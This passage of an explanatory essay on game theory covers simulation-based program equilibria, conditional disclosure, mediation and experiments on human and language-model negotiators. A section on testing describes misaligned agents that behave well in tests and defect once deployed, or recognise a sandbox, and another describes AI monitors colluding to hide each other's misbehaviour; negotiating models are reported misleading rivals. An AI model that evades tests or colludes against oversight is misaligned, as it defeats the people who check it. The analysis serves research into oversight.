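If simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 101, she loses slightly more than she would gain from a theft, but simulating still protects her against the guessing game. She simulates about a quarter of the time, and Bob picks the guessing game less than 1 percent of the time.

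### Working out in advance whether simulation would help

Kovařík and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether adding simulation to a game creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. No known method can therefore decide this quickly for every game.

The worst cases may be rare. If the payoffs in a table are random numbers, so that no two are tied, and simulation takes few resources, a computer can find all the equilibria with simulation in time proportional to the size of the table. In these equilibria, each player randomises between at most two options. Many games with several steps do have ties, because different plans often lead to the same payoff, so they don't meet these conditions.

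For a small game, an analyst can start with the commitment outcome, which is what happens if the simulator always simulates.

| Game | Without simulation | Commitment outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0, 0 | 25, 25 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Password game | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

She then has to check whether the price is high enough to matter and, as with the lorries, which of several equilibria the players started in.

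### If the program rolls dice

So far, the simulator could predict even the other player's random choices. But a program might get its random numbers from a source that the simulator can't copy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator who learns the probability of each action but not which action will come up. In rock-paper-scissors, she would learn only that her opponent plays each option a third of the time, which doesn't help her choose a move.

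This weaker kind of simulation fails in the trust game. In their version, Bob sends a robot to borrow money from Alice. Alice's payoff comes first, and for now she can't choose partial trust:

| | Alice trusts it fully | Alice trusts it partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate to 83.3 percent, where Alice expects to gain nothing by trusting the robot. The cost of simulating doesn't affect that decision because she has already paid it. Alice can foresee all this, so she knows that simulating can only lose her money. She therefore never simulates, and walks out as she would if she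 didn't have the option.

Theorem 5.1 generalises this to any game in which the simulator moves first and the simulated player sees her move before he responds, provided he never chooses a response when another would be better for both of them. In these games, simulating his probabilities never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the old ones. He can threaten to respond harshly to every move but one, and leave her with no more from that move than she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she gains nothing that would make simulating worthwhile.

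The gains return if Alice can choose partial trust, for example by secretly registering her business where taxes are higher but the banks are safer. If the robot cooperates less than 88.2 percent of the time, she switches from full to partial trust, which costs Bob money. So Bob has the robot cooperate 88.2 percent of the time, which still makes trusting it worth 5.9 to Alice. If simulating costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends this robot 92 percent of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8 percent. Alice simulates 31 percent of the time and otherwise partially trusts whichever robot he sends. She averages 3.4 and Bob 17.2. The sequel proves that simulation helps in a class of such games if full trust is profitable enough for the simulated player.

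In the password game, by contrast, the weaker simulation is better for both players. If he generates his password at random, she learns only that every password is equally likely, and the project goes ahead. More generally, simulating probabilities never removes an existing equilibrium, because a simulator who already knows which robot she faces has no reason to simulate it, but it may add worse equilibria. Kovařík and colleagues find that deciding whether it adds a better one is NP-hard, so this version is no easier to judge in general than the first.

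### Agents that recognise a test

A simulator might see neither the exact action nor the exact probabilities, but only a few trial runs. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a simulator can test an agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. The agent doesn't know whether it is in a test. In one example, a misaligned agent gets 10 if it misbehaves once deployed, 1 if it behaves, and nothing if it fails a test. Suppose there are exactly $n$ tests and the agent misbehaves with probability $b$ each time it acts. Its average payoff is

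$$(1-b)^n\,(1+9b)$$

which is highest when $b=(9-n)/(9n+9)$. An agent that faces one test misbehaves 44 percent of the time. With four tests it misbehaves 11 percent of the time, and with nine it never does. Repeated testing can therefore discipline an agent whose randomness nobody can predict, provided that the agent can't tell a test from the real thing.

Kovařík and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this last condition may be hard to meet as AI agents become more capable. They also assumed that simulation is always accurate and that only one agent can simulate the other. The simulated agent might also supply fake code, or change its code after sharing it.

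The trust game shows how reliable simulation must be. Suppose a simulation exposes a defecting AI only with probability $k$, perhaps because the AI sometimes recognises the sandbox and cooperates there. Even if Alice simulates every time, defecting earns Bobble $150(1-k)$ on average, which is more than the 25 it gets by cooperating unless $k$ is at least 5/6. If simulation catches 90 percent of defectors, the AI defects 7.8 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent under perfect simulation, and Alice averages 15.3 instead of 16.25. If it catches only 80 percent, Alice goes back to walking out, and both get nothing. Improving the detection rate from 50 to 80 percent would therefore help neither of them, while improving it from 80 to 90 percent would make the deal possible.

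### When each side can simulate the other

If two programs each begin by simulating the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. If both players use this program, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and the chain ends.

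*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why the trick stops working with three players. Each program must simulate two others, so every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never stop. The paper's solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how many levels of simulation there will be. These programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. The paper also proves that simulation can't sustain all of these outcomes without the shared list.

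The players could also watch a simulation together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) first considers two AI agents that watch a single simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and then play it for real. They still defect, because an agent that has just watched a simulation knows that it is in the real world, where its choice can't affect what the other agent does.

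The result changes if the agents in each simulation also watch a simulation before they act, with a 1 percent chance at each level that the device refuses to start another. No agent can then tell whether it is real. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3. Both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation below them. An agent that considers defecting has a 1 percent chance of being real, in which case it would gain 1. It has a 99 percent chance of being in a simulation, in which case the agents above will see the defection and defect too, and its real counterpart will get nothing instead of 2. Cooperating is therefore better, and remains so as long as the chance of refusal is no more than two-thirds.

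Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to playing the same game over and over without a fixed end. Like repeated games, it therefore has many equilibria, some of them bad. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and in another, one agent forces the other to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a 1 percent chance of refusal means 99 nested simulations on average.

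### Programs that know each other only partly

Programs can also read each other's code instead of running it, but this is difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top programs in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it had proved so fragile. More recently, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. Programs that make their cooperation conditional on each other's code could also be a remedy for information that would otherwise make players worse off.

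The cases that matter most for gradual improvements in prediction lie between total ignorance and full access to the code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies these cases with eight simple programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives a partly informative signal about which of the eight it is facing, and cooperates only if it is confident enough that its opponent is one it would want to cooperate with. Transparency here means the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

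When the programs require 80 percent confidence and the signals reflect how the opponent behaves, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears. In the experiment's simulations of populations where more successful programs spread, every population ends up fully cooperative at 0.48. Cooperation requires less transparency when the programs are less cautious (0.14 if they require 50 percent confidence) and full transparency when they require certainty.

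In the signal example, the first improvement in accuracy that changed anyone's behaviour caused fights, whereas here the first large change is from universal defection to universal cooperation. This is partly because of the payoffs, since nobody in the Prisoner's Dilemma is holding back from a risky demand, and partly because both programs become easier for each other to read at once, which gives each a reason to be trustworthy. The exact thresholds mean little outside this set of eight programs. Some of the outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs. If the main analysis assumes the wrong answer to it, high transparency still brings full cooperation, but not through a single threshold.

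Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of information don't affect the possible outcomes, however much of it the players have. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that acts differently but that the opponent can't distinguish from the original. Then, if neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Signals about an opponent's style, origin or past behaviour help only if they would change if the opponent's plans changed. Tests have the same weakness, because a program can behave well on every test input and differently on all others.

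Cooperation between programs may not benefit anyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems whose job is to monitor or challenge one another on behalf of people. If two such systems cooperated with each other, they would keep quiet about each other's misbehaviour, and the transparency that helps them avoid conflict would also help them collude.

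## Choose rules that keep information from doing harm

In many of the games so far, the players would have accepted a rule beforehand that stopped information from hurting them. Ann and Ben would have worn blindfolds, and the defender would have bound her AI to silence. No single rule works against every kind of harm, and each depends on something that may be missing:

| Cause of the harm | Possible rule | What the rule requires |
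|---|---|---|
| News arrives before people have shared a risk | Sign the agreement first | Someone to enforce it |
| Rivals respond to what a player knows | Let her refuse to learn it | Proof that she hasn't looked |
| Silence reveals weakness | Fix a disclosure policy in advance | No secret tests or extra disclosures |
| A strong side would exploit a weak one that told the truth | Confide in a mediator | Confidentiality, and a mediator prepared to walk away |
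| Proof of strength also exposes a secret | Disclose only to a rival who can't exploit the secret | Commitments that each side can check |

### Signing before anyone learns

Signing an agreement before the forecast protects the two farmers in the valley from the Hirshleifer effect, because a court can enforce it. In the dispute over the 100 acres, an outside enforcer would have to penalize breaking an even split by more than the 40 acres the stronger side could gain by fighting.

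Both sides must also sign before either knows who is stronger. A side that has secretly found out will accept an even split only if it is weaker, in which case its rival could have had 90 acres. A side that suspects its rival knows won't offer an even split, even if the suspicion is wrong.

### Refusing to look

Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, describe a government agency that needs one of two internet systems, E or F, with equal probability. A detailed report on the agency's work shows bidders which one it needs. A small company can invest in either system before bidding, and a large company can bid high or low. If the agency needs E, the payoffs are as follows, with the small company's first:

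| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Small company invests in E | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Small company doesn't invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Small company invests in F | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the agency needs F, the top and bottom rows trade places.

If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right system, the large one bids low, and each gets 1. If the small company hasn't read it and the large one can see that, the small company doesn't invest, because investing blindly would leave it worse off whatever the large company bids. The large company then bids high, and each gets 2. The agency is worse off in this case, because it wanted low bids and the right system.

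Taneva and Wiseman assume that the refusal is public and irrevocable. The small company could do this by submitting its bid before the report comes out. A promise not to read the report would fail, because the small company could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by reading it in secret. The large company would expect this and bid low, and a small company that had kept its promise would get nothing.

The safeguard doesn't have to be perfect. The large company prefers to bid high as long as it thinks the chance that its rival has read the report is below two-thirds. Suppose a lock on the report works 40 percent of the time, and only the small company knows whether it worked. The large company still bids high. The small company averages 2.6, but the large one averages 0.8, which is less than it would get if both had openly read the report.

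Taneva and Wiseman prove that the option to refuse information can also leave every player worse off, even when the person supplying it wants to help them all. This can happen because she may have to change what she offers to make them willing to look at it.

An earlier version of *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2022) describes other uses of deliberate ignorance. For example, a powerful buyer may publicly decline to learn a supplier's private information so that the supplier can invest without fear of losing the whole gain. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) shows that someone with only two possible actions can do as well by limiting what she sees as by committing to a response to each message.

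An AI system might also be able to look at information and then forget it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, give the example of a shopkeeper who sees the same customer on two days. The customer will pay up to some amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. If the shopkeeper remembers a sale, he raises the price the next day, so the customer is reluctant to buy on the first day, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the customer knows that the shopkeeper will forget, the shopkeeper can charge ½ each day and earn 0.50 on average.

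### Fixing a disclosure policy

A policy fixed in advance can prevent unravelling. In the game with strong and weak defenders, the best policy was a public test that passed 80 percent of strong defenders and 40 percent of weak ones. This policy gave the defender an average of 2.6.

Suppose she can retake the test if she fails, and publish only a pass. Then 96 percent of strong defenders and 64 percent of weak ones can show a pass. Only 60 percent of the defenders who show a pass are strong, which is too few for the attacker to leave them alone. Of the rest, 10 percent are strong, so he makes a major attack on them. Once he knows about the second attempt, the defender's average falls to −0.2.

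If he knew exactly how many attempts she would make, the AI could compensate with a harder test. With two attempts, a test that passes 55 percent of strong defenders and 23 percent of weak ones on each attempt restores the original rates. This doesn't work if he is unsure how often she will try.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more. They prove that she can't get the full benefit of commitment in any equilibrium if she could gain from selective disclosure after running the best experiment and the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many more she can run. A binding policy therefore has to cover both which tests the AI runs and which results it publishes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) also notes that a sender who chooses her tests in private can deviate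 on both.

### Confiding in a mediator

A mediator can help when weak sides would tell the truth only if their rivals might not hear it. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who can propose settlements but can't enforce them.

To illustrate the model, suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each side is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, so a war between them is worth 0.64 to the strong side and 0.16 to the weak one. A war between equals is worth 0.4 to each. A strong side that knows its rival is weak will therefore refuse an even split.

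The mediator meets each side alone, asks how strong it is, and then does the following:

- If both are weak, she proposes an even split.
- If only one is strong, she proposes 0.64 for the strong side and 0.36 for the weak one 69 percent of the time. Otherwise she proposes an even split.
- If both are strong, she proposes an even split 43 percent of the time. Otherwise she gives up, and they fight.

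When a strong side hears a proposal for an even split, it can't tell whether its rival is weak. The chance that the rival is weak is 5/12, so a fight is worth 5/12 × 0.64 + 7/12 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the even split, and the strong side has no reason to refuse. A weak side has no reason to claim strength, because it might then have to fight a strong rival.

With a mediator, war breaks out 14 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if the two sides don't communicate and 21 percent at best if they truthfully tell each other their strength. Hörner and colleagues prove that an arbitrator who can enforce her decisions could do no better than the mediator.

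The mediator has to keep confidences and be willing to walk away. When both sides are strong, an even split would be better for both than war. But if she always proposed one in that case, weak sides would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may be no better than direct talks if she can't commit to walking away. They also note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in confidential mediation when the sides are unsure about each other's costs of fighting rather than their chances of winning.

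### When peace talks lead to more arming

An institution that settles disputes can also change how people prepare for them. In the model from *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019), each side secretly decides whether to arm before talks begin. They find that direct talks can lead to more arming and more war, but the right kind of mediation reduces arming.

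Suppose that becoming strong costs 0.09 in the example above. Without talks, a strong side averages 0.52 and a weak one 0.43. The difference just covers the cost, so it is an equilibrium for each side to arm half the time. Now suppose that direct talks settle one in ten of the disputes between two strong sides. Being strong becomes less dangerous, so more sides arm:

| | Chance of war if each side still arms half the time | Chance that each side arms in equilibrium | Chance of war in equilibrium | Average payoff after the cost of arming |
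|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.430 |
| Direct talks | 22.5% | 56% | 28% | 0.422 |
| Best mediation | 14% | 44% | 17% | 0.443 |

Direct talks reduce the risk of war between sides that have already armed, but raise it when the sides expect the talks in advance. Mediation makes arming less attractive because a weak side sometimes gets an even split with a strong one. But when fewer sides are strong, a strong side has less to fear from a fight and the mediator has to give up more often, so the chance of war rises from 14 to 17 percent.

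Meirowitz and colleagues prove that direct talks do harm when arming costs are neither very high nor very low. An analyst who judged the talks only by the disputes that reached them would think the talks were working.

### Programs that make promises to each other

Players may be able to use computer programs to make promises that depend on each other. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

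Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the version of the game used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If both players submit Tennenholtz's program, each gets 3. A player who submits a different program against it faces defection and gets at most 1. Comparing two pieces of code also takes little work, whereas Alice had to pay a programmer to simulate Bobble's AI.

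The players still have to arrive at the right equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues show that any equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes is also an equilibrium of the program game, so two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too. Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, since one extra space in the code would cause defection. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), later programs avoid this by cooperating when they can prove that the opponent will reciprocate, though someone might still exploit them.

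### Disclosing only to a rival who can't exploit the secret

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend program equilibrium to players with private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of their work, analyses a country that can't prove its strength without exposing a weak point.

Suppose country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and only it knows which. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. If country 1 attacks the right place, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3. If it attacks the wrong one, it loses 0.2, so it won't attack on a guess.

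If country 2 discloses nothing, country 1 offers it 0.2, the least that a weak country 2 will accept. A strong country 2 refuses and fights, which gets it 0.6 on average. It could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, and country 1 would then offer 0.6. But country 1 would also learn country 2's weak point and attack it, leaving country 2 with 0.3. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries fight.

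DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a commitment device, which could be a program. It reads the other players' devices, then decides whom to tell its owner's private information and what action to take. In equilibrium, everyone submits the agreed device, which follows three rules:

1. Disclose the owner's information to every player who has submitted the agreed device.
2. If everyone has submitted it, carry out the agreed plan, which can depend on what the players have disclosed.
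3. If one player has submitted something else, tell that player nothing and join the others in holding her payoff as low as possible.

The devices don't wait for each other to disclose first, because each checks only which device the other player has submitted. In the war example, the agreed plan could give country 2 a share of 0.65 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak, and forbid an attack on the weak point. Each side then gains 0.05 on average:

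| Arrangement | Chance of war | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, or inspectors who would see everything | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Inspectors who can check strength alone | 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Conditional disclosure | 0% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If inspectors can check strength alone, unravelling prevents the war without any such devices, although country 1 then gets the whole gain.

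The general theorem says which payoffs such devices can sustain. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some coordinated plan would produce them. Each player $j$ must also get at least as much as she could while the others punish her and tell her nothing. If $t_j$ is her private information and $x_j(t_j)$ is her payoff, this means

$$x_j(t_j)\;\ge\;\max_{a_j}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_j(t,a_j,\tau_{-j})\mid t_j\big]$$

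where $t$ is everyone's private information, $a_j$ is her action and $\tau_{-j}$ is the others' punishment, which must be the same whatever her information is. A player who submits a different device gets at most the right-hand side, so she can't gain by it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can sustain every payoff profile that meets both conditions, and no others.

An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covers devices that can't disclose anything. It adds the condition that no player gains by lying about her private information. The settlement above fails that condition because a weak country 2 would get 0.65 instead of 0.25 by claiming to be strong, so promises without proof can't support the settlement.

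### Making the promises hold

The devices in this theorem recognise only exact copies of the agreed design. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more flexible program, based on Oesterheld's, that simulates the other programs and cooperates if they disclose and cooperate. Like Oesterheld's, it cooperates without checking with some probability $\varepsilon$ at each level of simulation. A player could gain at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{-2}-1$ times the highest payoff in the game by submitting a different program, or about 2 percent of that payoff if $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent.

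A player must also be able to show that the code she shared is the code that will run. Schlegel and Sun discuss secure areas inside computer chips that can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running there. Two countries could send AI inspectors to each other's bases, let them negotiate inside such an area, and then erase what they had learned. If country 1's inspector forgot the weak point, country 1 would again have to guess where to attack, with an expected value of ½ × 0.1 − ½ × 0.2 = −0.05. But researchers have extracted secrets from these chips by measuring their timing and memory use, and erasing the inspector's memory doesn't help if it has kept a copy elsewhere.

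Sharing code can reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for a program's strategy from its private data. Alternatively, copies of both programs could inspect each other in an isolated environment that reports only their decisions and deletes everything if either copy tries to send out private information.

Even honest programs may be incompatible. Developers who work separately may train neural networks that can't interpret each other's commitments, or that use different standards for a fair settlement. If country 1's program requires an average of 0.60 and country 2's requires 0.50, they can't agree, because there is only 1 to share. Each program may then classify the other as cheating, and the countries may fight a war that disclosure could have prevented.

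### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) train agents by trial and error to make commitments. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent chooses its own action.

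In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. An agent can safely propose to cooperate, because it can still refuse to commit if the other proposes to defect. During training, each agent accounts for how its proposal affects the other's willingness to commit. They learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to refuse to commit if the other proposed to defect. Agents trained by a standard method without commitments learned to defect, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

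The method also worked when no single-round agreement could benefit both sides. In one game, an agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, so each gained an average of ½ per round. In another game, up to ten agents chose whether to contribute to a shared fund. They accepted more than 99 percent of joint proposals when the training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

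These experiments leave out the hardest parts of conditional disclosure. The agents have no secrets to protect, because they all see the same state, and no code to check, because the environment enforces every agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that neural networks could learn when to disclose and when to cooperate, but left open how to train them.

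## Test the prediction on people and on language models

The theory so far assumes that players work out their best moves and expect each other to do the same. People and AI systems often don't, so we need experiments to learn whether better information hurts them.

In a good experiment, the players face the same game with and without the information. The experimenter also has to control who knows that a player has received it, since secret advice helped the defender with the AI adviser, but advice the attacker knew about hurt her. The experimenter has to record both how often the players fight and what each of them earns, because information can make a player worse off without causing a fight.

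### Bidders who see each other's valuations

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested whether shared information lowers people's earnings and whether people would turn it down if it did. They recruited 124 people at the University of California, Berkeley, most of whom took part in an auction. In each of ten rounds, two strangers made secret bids for a piece of art. The higher bidder paid her bid and received whatever the art was worth to her. In one version both bidders saw what the art was worth to each of them, and in the other each saw only her own value.

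In one round the valuations were 50 and 49. If both bidders know this, the stronger one has to bid about 49 to be sure of winning, so she earns about 1. If neither knows the other's valuation, each bids well below her own to leave room for a profit. The harm depends on the valuations being close, as they were in most rounds. A bidder who values the art far more than her rival does might gain from knowing it.

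Bidders who saw both valuations averaged 5.91, compared with 8.04 for those who saw only their own. The gap had not closed by the last round, when the averages were 4.08 and 9.73.

Before the auction, Jamison and Karlan explained both versions and asked people which they preferred and how much that preference was worth to them. A computer then assigned each person to a version at random. Those who got the version they preferred paid the amount they had named, and the rest received that amount. Of the 105 people in the table of results, 72 preferred to see both valuations, although the text of the paper gives the share as about half. Among these 72, those who got their preferred version averaged 5.59, and those who didn't averaged 8.01.

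Jamison and Karlan suggest that many people dislike unknown odds so much that they will pay to avoid them. They had earlier asked every participant to bet on drawing a red ball from either an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or one with an unknown mixture. Those who avoided the unknown mixture were more likely to want both valuations. So we can't count on people to refuse information that will hurt them.

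The experiment shows that public information can lower both players' payoffs in practice. However, each bidder learns her rival's valuation and also learns that her rival knows hers, so we can't tell which of these lowers payoffs. The experiment also isn't evidence about conflict, since somebody always wins the art and most of what the bidders lose goes to the auctioneer.

### Private information in zero-sum games

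In theory, a player in a zero-sum game can't be made worse off by learning something that the other player doesn't. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested this at the University of Strasbourg with a game much like the one about the broken scanner. The state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Player 1 wins 10 if he chooses Top in state 1 or Bottom in state 2, unless player 2 blocks him by choosing Right in state 1 or Left in state 2. Otherwise, player 2 wins the 10. They play one to five rounds in the same state, and each sees the other's past moves.

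If player 1 knows the state and always acts on it, player 2 can infer the state after the first round and block him from then on. Player 1 would then average a payoff of only 1 per round over five rounds, compared with 2.5 if neither player knew the state. So people who can't help using what they know could do worse when they know the state.

In 33 pairs, player 1 knew the state. In other pairs neither player knew it, and both were aware of this. Player 1's average payoffs per round were:

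| Number of rounds | Player 1 knows the state | Nobody knows the state | Difference | Difference in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 2.50 | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 3.09 | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Informed players did reveal too much of what they knew, as player 2's moves matched the state more often than they should have. Knowing the state still never hurt the informed players, though the evidence is weaker for games of two and four rounds. Information also helped in the two other zero-sum games Jacquemet and Koessler tested. The zero-sum guarantee therefore seems to hold for people who play imperfectly. We can't learn about fighting from these games, because zero-sum players have no joint payoff for a fight to destroy.

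### Language models that learn each other's valuations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are convenient subjects because a researcher can run the same game hundreds of times with agents that remember nothing of earlier games. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models different amounts of true information about each other and told each agent to maximise its own gains. They measured the total gains and how the agents divided them.

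In the first of three settings, two agents trade goods. Suppose agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has the reverse. A values each X at 20 and each Y at 80, and B values them the other way around. If they swap two X for two Y, each gains 120. But A would rather give one X for B's two Y, which would gain A 140 and B only 40, reducing the total gain from 240 to 180.

This demand is risky if A knows only that B prefers X to Y. If B valued X at 60 and Y at 40, it would lose by accepting. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B still gains from the deal and safely ask for more. A's ignorance had kept its demands modest, as the proposer's did in the signal example.

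Some models behaved this way. When agents learned each other's exact values rather than only which good the other preferred, the total gains of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7 to 90.8 percent of the maximum, and those of GPT-5.1 fell from 97.2 to 88.4 percent. In markets that gave B more scope for such demands, GPT-6 Sol more than doubled its counteroffers that raised the proposer's own gain but lowered the total. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points in those markets, and A's fell by 22.5.

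Other models did better with exact values. Total gains rose from 68.9 to 79.0 percent for GPT-6 Luna and from 72.1 to 85.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. These two had been missing good trades, whereas GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had already been finding nearly all of them and had little room to improve. Harder problems also leave more room for improvement. When the agents had ten kinds of goods to trade, exact values increased the total gains of nine of the ten models.

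In the second setting, two agents bargained over the price of one good, and any agreement created the same total gain. The agents learned either only that some price would suit both sides or exactly what the good was worth to each. When they had four messages to reach a deal, knowing the exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 percent but made the agreements much less equal. On a scale from 0 for a completely one-sided deal to 1 for an even split, the average score fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (equivalent to 94–6).

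This information raised the rate of agreement from 35 to 47 percent but made the split less even, so the two measures lead to opposite judgments of it. If an agent is equally likely to make the first offer or to receive it, its average share of the available gains is half the rate of agreement. Each agent should therefore have welcomed the information before it knew its role. Only an agent that already knew it would have the role with the smaller share had reason to object.

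In the third setting, three buyers and three sellers each named one price without seeing the others'. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and so on down, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. With exact values, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers offered less in nine, so many trades that would have benefited both sides fell through. Total gains fell for nine models. They fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4 to 62.1 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7.

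These failed trades are the closest thing in the study to conflict that hurts both sides, since both would have preferred a deal. They also happened when everyone was fully informed, which should make agreement easiest according to Fearon's argument. But two agents who know everyone's values still have to settle how to divide the gain, and in this auction they had no chance to correct incompatible claims. In the second setting, where agents could haggle across six messages, knowing the exact values improved the results of seven of the ten models on a score that counts both agreement and balance.

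Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator, a third copy of the model that proposed a trade for both agents to accept or refuse. When the mediator had exact values, its proposals achieved nearly the maximum total gain, whereas agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with less detail. This fits the advice to confide in a mediator instead of a rival, although the mediator also had a different goal from the agents, to maximise the total gain.

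The study comes close to the test we need, but it varies how much detail agents receive, not how accurate their estimates are. Everything the agents learned was true, so none of them received a signal that is right only, say, 70 percent of the time. In the main comparisons, both sides also received the extra detail together.

### Informed bargainers that get less

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, informed the two sides separately. A buyer and a seller each had a private limit, which was the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. They sent each other messages and made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. An agent either knew the other's limit or knew only the range it came from. The buyer's share of the available gains, in percent, over 80 trials per model and condition was:

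| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the buyer knows | Only the seller knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7 | 35.1 | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0 | 36.9 | 66.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0 | 33.4 | 59.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4 | 34.5 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

In all five models, a player got less when it was the only one to learn its rival's limit. Buyers lost 6 to 21 percentage points, and sellers lost 15 to 19. An informed player would have done better if its rival had been informed too.

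The uninformed agents gained by being stubborn. In about two-thirds of trials, they opened with demands beyond their rival's true limit because they didn't know it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's point that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. The informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more than when both sides were informed, as if knowing a deal was possible made them eager to close it. They also tended to mislead their rivals about their own limits, but this didn't get them a better price.

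Information seems to have harmed the agents here, though perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. The defender with the AI adviser lost because the attacker changed his behaviour, whereas these informed agents lost largely because they changed their own. They didn't follow Savage's advice, which would have worked if an uninformed rival would have behaved the same way regardless. An informed agent could then have ignored the other's limit and bargained as it did when neither side knew.

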